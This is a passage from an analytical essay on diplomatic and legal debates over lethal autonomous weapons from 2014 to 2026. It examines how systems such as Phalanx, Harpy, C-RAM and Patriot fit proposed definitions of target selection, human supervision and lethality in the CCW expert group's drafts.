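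Writing outside the meetings was more specific. A month before the second meeting, the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.’s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons* listed Phalanx, Harpy, Brimstone and the SGR-A1 as weapons that might count as autonomous. Monika Chansoria, an Indian analyst who spoke at the second meeting, wrote about deployed autonomous weapons that November, naming Phalanx, Iron Dome and Germany's Mantis (Chansoria 2015).

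| Occasion | Speaker or writer | Weapons named |
|---|---|---|
| First CCW meeting, 2014 | Scharre | None in Wareham's summary |
| Probably circulated for the first CCW meeting | Arkin | Patriot, Phalanx |
| Second CCW meeting, 2015 | Scharre | Classes only |
| Third CCW meeting, 2016 | ICRC | Classes only |
| Outside the meetings, 2015 | Heritage Foundation | Phalanx, Harpy, Brimstone, SGR-A1 |
| Outside the meetings, 2015 | Chansoria | Phalanx, Mantis, Iron Dome |
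| Outside the meetings, 2018 | Scharre | Aegis, Patriot, Harpy |

### Existing weapons as a test of "meaningful human control"

Matthew Waxman argued against a requirement of meaningful human control by warning that it could call many existing systems into doubt. On this argument, a standard may be wrong if defences that armed forces have relied on for decades fail it. Waxman told the 2014 meeting that existing law already provided a robust system for regulating new weapons, and that a ban would be unnecessary and inappropriate.

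Article 36, the group that proposed the standard, stated in a memorandum for the same meeting that people already expect human control over when, where and how weapons are used, and over their effects (Article 36, 2014). It feared that greater autonomy would erode this expectation. Its benchmark was therefore existing practice, though not every existing weapon would necessarily meet the standard.

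Richard Moyes, a director of Article 36, used the standard to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. He applied it to "individual attacks", a phrase from the title of his 2016 talk to the ICRC. His colleague Thomas Nash had told the first CCW meeting that the principles of humanity could require people to reason morally about each attack, and that weapons that did not allow such control should be prohibited.

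Much then depends on what counts as one attack. If each burst from Phalanx is a separate attack, nobody deliberates over any attack, and Waxman's warning is correct. If the attack includes everything the gun does during one alert, the commander deliberates when deciding to switch it on. The second reading fits current practice better, but it needs a limit, or a weapon's week-long patrol could count as a single attack. The ICRC's concern with duration and area would supply that limit.

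### Three labels at Versoix

Moyes spoke at the ICRC's own meeting, held at Versoix, near Geneva, on 15–16 March 2016, four weeks before the separate CCW meeting began. Fourteen individual experts and representatives of 20 states attended the ICRC meeting, which produced three different labels for short-range missile and rocket defences.

Brian Hall, a Pentagon speaker, called C-RAM semi-autonomous, while Ajey Lele, a retired Indian officer, called Iron Dome fully autonomous. The ICRC noted in its background paper that some states call such defences "human-supervised autonomous" weapons.

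The speakers disagreed more about which part of the machines' operation to describe than about the machines themselves. The speaker on C-RAM emphasised that the commander keeps the decision to attack by choosing when to activate the system. But the Directive reserves "semi-autonomous" for weapons that engage targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and it is hard to see how a crew could have selected a rocket that the enemy has not yet fired. The Pentagon's own category of human-supervised autonomous weapons fits C-RAM better.

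Lele's label leaves out Iron Dome's crew. "Human-supervised autonomous" is the most informative of the three labels because it describes both the machine's role and the operator's, but it is accurate for Iron Dome only when the crew lets the system fire by itself.

One participant proposed setting the labels aside and examining which restrictions on time, place and target kept these weapons within the law. The ICRC had been recommending a similar approach since 2014.

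### Whether the definition is too broad

Some participants at Versoix objected that the ICRC's definition was too broad, particularly for regulation, because it included weapons that states regard as legal. One said states would need a narrower definition before they could agree on rules. The ICRC said it was not using the definition to develop new law or establish a prohibition. Another participant defended the broad approach because it let people study existing weapons and find out what made their use lawful.

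A treaty would not have to treat everything within its definition alike. It could exempt ship and base defences, as Directive 3000.09 does, and that would answer the objection. States might still worry that negotiators would later narrow the exemption, which is a reason to draft it carefully.

In May 2021 the ICRC proposed rules based on its broad definition, so participants who had regulation in mind in 2016 were right to take the wording seriously. It called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It proposed to regulate the rest by limiting their targets, the duration, area and scale of their use, and the situations in which armed forces may use them. It also wanted people to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

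Under these rules, navies could probably keep using Phalanx against missiles much as they do now. A sentry gun that fired at people by itself would be illegal. Harpy's targets would probably be acceptable, since the radars that direct anti-aircraft missiles are military objects by nature, but letting it search for hours with no way to recall it would be much harder to justify.

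## Where the views part: selection, supervision and lethality

The crew launching a Harpy chooses a type of radar and an area, and the weapon finds the particular radar it hits. Governments that call Harpy automated and governments that call it autonomous agree on these facts but disagree about whether the crew or the weapon has "selected" the target. They also disagree about how much it matters that someone can stop a weapon, and about whether a weapon aimed at equipment belongs in talks about *lethal* weapons.

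### Who selects the target

Alan Schuller, a lieutenant colonel at the US Naval War College, made the best case for saying that the crew selects the target. He told the ICRC's 2016 meeting at Versoix that a person who gives a machine a narrowly defined target has selected that target, provided the machine can establish precisely what an object is and where it is before attacking. This holds even if nobody is involved at the moment of the strike. According to the ICRC's report of the meeting, his test is whether the machine's actions can reasonably be traced back to a human decision to attack "the target or class of target".

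Schuller thought people kept the decision to kill as long as they could reasonably predict that the weapon would comply with IHL. He wanted lawyers to look for combinations of functions that together hand over that decision, instead of a line between automated and autonomous weapons. One function he mentioned was the ability to loiter for a long time.

The argument works well for a missile fired at one ship whose position the crew knows, but it is less convincing for Harpy. Schuller's narrow target is defined by both the kind of object and its location in time and space, and Harpy's crew specifies only the first with any precision. The words "or class of target" cover Harpy, but they remove the narrowness that made the argument persuasive. Without it, a crew could claim to have selected every military vehicle in a province.

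Heather Roff, then at the universities of Oxford and Arizona State, surveyed more than 230 missiles and bombs deployed by five countries that together accounted for 74 per cent of the world's arms trade: the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. She coded almost all the data as zero or one to avoid arguing over whether each weapon was "automatic" or "autonomous". A weapon scored one if it could find an object, match it to a stored library of targets and fire on it, as did a close-in defence system that could rank threats and fire by itself.

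Roff told the Versoix meeting that "selection" in current weapons may be better thought of as "detection". Their sensors recognise objects that match a library people have loaded, and the weapons can fire only on a match. Some anti-ship missiles choose among several ships, but apparently by ranking them under criteria that people set beforehand, and none of the weapons could set its own goals.

This describes the software well, but when several objects match, detecting one amounts to choosing it. If three radars are transmitting in Harpy's area and it dives on one, the crews of the other two survive because of what the seeker detected first or ranked highest. Roff herself spoke of weapons "selecting" targets when a commander chooses only the battlespace and cannot know which targets the weapons will destroy. Her coding could not capture this difference, since it would give a score of one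 to both a shell that scans a small patch of ground and a weapon that searches for hours.

Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, divides the work more finely in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Attackers have a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari breaks this duty into four tasks:

1. gathering information about the object;
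2. assessing how reliable the information is;
3. classifying the object in law;
4. confirming that the object about to be hit is the one so classified.

With Harpy, people do the third task in advance by deciding that active enemy air-defence radars are military objectives. They also load the radar signatures and set the confidence required for a match. The weapon does the other three tasks after launch. The fourth task matters because the duty concerns the particular object under attack. In Sari's example, knowing that mobile rocket launchers are legitimate targets does not establish that a sensor has detected a launcher and not an ice-cream van.

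A sensor-fuzed shell such as BONUS also has to pick out the particular vehicle, but its crew can know much more about what it will hit than the crew of a Harpy NG, which can loiter for nine hours. If a shell is in the air for one minute, a civilian car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 800 metres in that time, so a car beside the target when the shell arrives was within 800 metres when the crew fired. In nine hours, the same car could cover 450 kilometres. The area from which someone could arrive grows with the square of the time, so it is almost 300,000 times as large for the Harpy NG. Few people in that area will ever go near a radar, but the crew cannot rule them out by studying the area before launch.

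The same weapon can therefore be classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. Under US military definitions, a missile that recognises tanks is semi-autonomous when an operator fires it at a tank he has identified, and autonomous when he sends it to loiter until it finds one.

### Whether a person who can press stop is in control

Operators cannot recall the original Harpy after launch, but they can intervene in the operation of Phalanx, C-RAM and Iron Dome. At Versoix, defenders of these three systems relied partly on safety records, such as C-RAM's 11 years without a reported incident of civilian harm. Brian Hall of the Pentagon said C-RAM had shot down missiles and mortar rounds in hundreds of attacks since 2005.

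A clean record of that size puts a rough upper limit on the risk but does not show that it is negligible. If each engagement has a probability *p* of harming civilians, the chance of *n* engagements without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If Hall's "hundreds" is taken as 300, the chance of a clean record falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 1 per cent. So the record is good evidence against a risk much higher than one in a hundred, provided that someone would have reported any harm. It cannot distinguish a risk of one in 500 from one in 5,000.

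Ajey Lele's figure for Iron Dome, about 90 per cent of incoming threats intercepted, reflects how many rockets got through, not how often the system mistook harmless objects for rockets. Iron Dome has occasionally misidentified friendly aircraft, which is the kind of mistake an operator is there to catch.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 in April, killing its pilot. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found in 2004 that the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. The aircraft did not answer the radio query that identifies friendly aircraft. The operators had about a minute to decide, did not catch the error, and fired in self-defence. The board criticised classification criteria that were too general and training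 that had not prepared crews to identify false alarms. A task force of the US Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

A minute is about three times what a Phalanx operator might have between the ranking of a subsonic missile and the first shot. The extra time seems to have helped the Patriot crew little because they had hardly any information that the computer lacked. The speaker at Versoix who said that Patriot had hit friendly forces in two of 13 engagements was probably referring to these losses. It is unclear whether any delegation raised them at the CCW meetings. They would have been awkward for both sides, since people decided to fire on the Tornado and their approval did not prevent the mistake.

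The power to stop a weapon is therefore of little use unless the operator learns in time of a reason to stop it. One speaker at Versoix said that stationary missile defences operate autonomously 95 per cent of the time, and that intervening at specific points in the remaining 5 per cent helps people keep control. For C-RAM, the most useful of these interventions are probably deciding when to switch the system on and which flight paths to keep out of its firing zones, with the stop button as a backup.

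One participant asked what would happen if Trophy, an Israeli system that protects vehicles from anti-tank rockets, were on an unmanned vehicle and lost contact with its operator. The speaker replied that nobody should use it where communications are unreliable, and that an operator who let it run anyway would be accountable. The operator could therefore be accountable for a weapon that he or she was unable to stop.

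### The dispute over South Korea's sentry gun

Accounts conflict on whether the SGR-A1 needs an operator. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2007 that the gun had an automatic mode in which it could shoot without a human decision, although a Samsung engineer told the magazine that a person should decide. In 2010 a Samsung spokesman told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that the guns could not fire automatically. At Versoix, a participant said that the Korean sentry guns did not select and attack targets autonomously and that a person fired them by remote control.

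All three accounts could be true if Samsung developed an automatic mode and left it out of the guns it delivered. The statement at Versoix is good evidence of how South Korea uses the guns, but weaker evidence of what they can do. The evidence on Israel's Sentry Tech has the same limit, because when a participant asked whether it could also fire autonomously, the speaker answered only that it was *used* to fire by remote control.

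The ICRC has pointed out that a change of software could remove the human step. Other governments would find this very hard to detect, because the turret would look the same. A rule based on how armies use these guns would therefore be difficult to verify, and a rule based on capability would require governments to open their software to inspection.

### Whether "lethal" or "defensive" draws a better line

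All the missile and rocket defences that speakers described at Versoix are for use against objects, and one participant concluded that they were not "lethal" weapons. At the CCW meetings, Switzerland and Pakistan treated force against objects as part of the subject, while Japan spoke of human targets. The mandate gives the narrower reading some support, since the subject's name includes the word "lethal".

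Harpy is a hard case for the narrower reading. It targets radar transmitters, but the people operating them are often in a cabin or vehicle nearby, and an explosion that destroys the antenna may kill them, as those who launch Harpy know. If Harpy is not lethal because its seeker measures a signal, then lethality depends on the type of sensor. A better test would be whether deaths are a foreseeable result of hitting the target. Harpy would count as lethal under this test, as would Phalanx, because it can fire on aircraft and boats. C-RAM would not, because the mortar rounds it fires at carry no people.

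The Czech distinction between search-and-destroy operations and air defence would rule out Harpy. Its owners could reply that destroying enemy radars protects their own aircraft. A speaker at Versoix thought that offensive systems could be distinguished from defensive ones only case by case.

The distinction works better if "defensive" describes what triggers the weapon rather than the commander's purpose, which is too loose a test. Phalanx fires at something already approaching the ship, whereas Harpy may attack a radar that is threatening nobody at that moment. Even a definition based on triggers would not have protected the Tornado, because it was flying towards the battery that shot it down.

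### How the drafts of 2025 and 2026 treat selection

The GGE worked on these questions through a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced in 2024 and revised after each round of talks. He also wrote a background paper on the critical functions in 2025 and added further thoughts that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Sari reports that the background paper distinguished identification before a weapon is activated from identification afterwards, which ranges from finding new targets to matching an object with a stored profile.

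The group dropped "identify" from the draft in May 2025, leaving "select" and "engage", but restored it in December. Sari would have left it out and treated identification as part of selection. If the definition lists three verbs, a government might claim that a token human contribution to one of them takes a weapon outside the definition.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to perform those tasks. Under this definition, a weapon still counts if a person sets the parameters of its targets, which contradicts a common argument for treating Phalanx and Harpy as merely automated. States are also asked to review significant modifications to "existing LAWS", although sixteen states had affirmed ten years earlier that there were none.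 But the draft allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so governments could still exempt ship and base defences.

By the final session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the draft excluded a weapon if the people responsible for an attack had themselves determined the target or group of targets. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records the disagreement over that exception. Ireland warned that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a system operates and the further it ranges. Harpy differs from a shell in both respects. The chair proposed requiring people to determine the "moment of engagement" as well. Britain objected that nobody sets the precise moment for mines, loitering munitions or even precision-guided munitions, and suggested "circumstances"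 instead. Singapore made the same objection for missiles and torpedoes. Czechia asked the group to avoid automatically including air and missile defences and the active protection systems on vehicles.

On the last day, the chair put on record how the group understood the exception. According to a United Nations transcript, a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of target and the system determines which objects in that class to engage, the system counts as a LAWS.

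This nearly settles the argument about selection. A human who chooses only a "class of target", in Schuller's phrase, no longer counts as the one who selects. The case is different for submunitions that pick out vehicles within a chosen group. CNAS (2021) gives an American example, a missile designed to release six anti-armour submunitions over a concentration of targets that operators had selected. The table applies the chair's explanation to weapons in service.

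| Weapon and use | What people determine | Does it seem to count as a LAWS? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at one ship | The ship | No |
| BONUS fired at a column the crew has identified | The column | No |
| BONUS fired where vehicles are likely to be | A class of target and a small area | Yes |
| Harpy | A class of radar and a large area | Yes |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Limits on path and speed | Yes, unless governments exempt it |
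| SGR-A1 | The person to be shot, as the army uses it | Only if it has an automatic mode |

### Lethality and supervision in the same drafts

The December text also states that a weapon still counts as a LAWS when it is used to damage objects or injure people without killing them. In August the chair proposed adding "with lethal force" to the main definition, because some delegations would not accept the paragraph without it. South Korea and Australia supported the phrase. Panama objected that a civilian might lose a limb and survive, and asked whether the weapon would then fall outside the definition.

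China wanted to go further by limiting the definition to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". This would have excluded both Harpy and Phalanx, which their makers designed to destroy equipment. The chair replied that armies often use weapons for purposes their designers did not intend, citing the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved highly effective against tanks. He later recorded that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on design or primary function. Whether a system counts depends on what it is capable of, including how it can engage a target, so a Harpy that could kill a radar crew counts even if it hits an unattended antenna.

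Supervision remains the least settled of the three points. The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" without defining it. It lists measures for securing such control, including limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, but sets no figures. Under the draft, a LAWS should also allow timely deactivation "and/or" have a mechanism such as self-destruction. A loitering munition that nobody can recall could therefore meet the condition by destroying itself when it finds no target, but this would not prevent a mistaken attack. On the last day, Türkiye said it did not read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

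The ICRC (2026) had urged governments before the session not to weaken or narrow the definition. It also recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, but the draft did not contain one. Without such a ban, a sentry gun that fired by itself would count as a LAWS but would be unlawful only if it broke the other rules.

### The outcome in 2026

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair explained that the group had recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November endorse the agreed elements and decide how to continue the work. Austria complained there that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, but still considered the elements a solid basis for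 negotiating a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also judged the text sufficient to begin negotiations, though it said the report did not fully reflect the group's progress.

Midway through the Review Conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they make up a large majority of its 128 parties, but the CCW decides by consensus. The conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). On 20 November it extended the GGE's drafting work to 2028 and left the group to recommend whether the result should be legally binding (日本時事新聞,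 *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).
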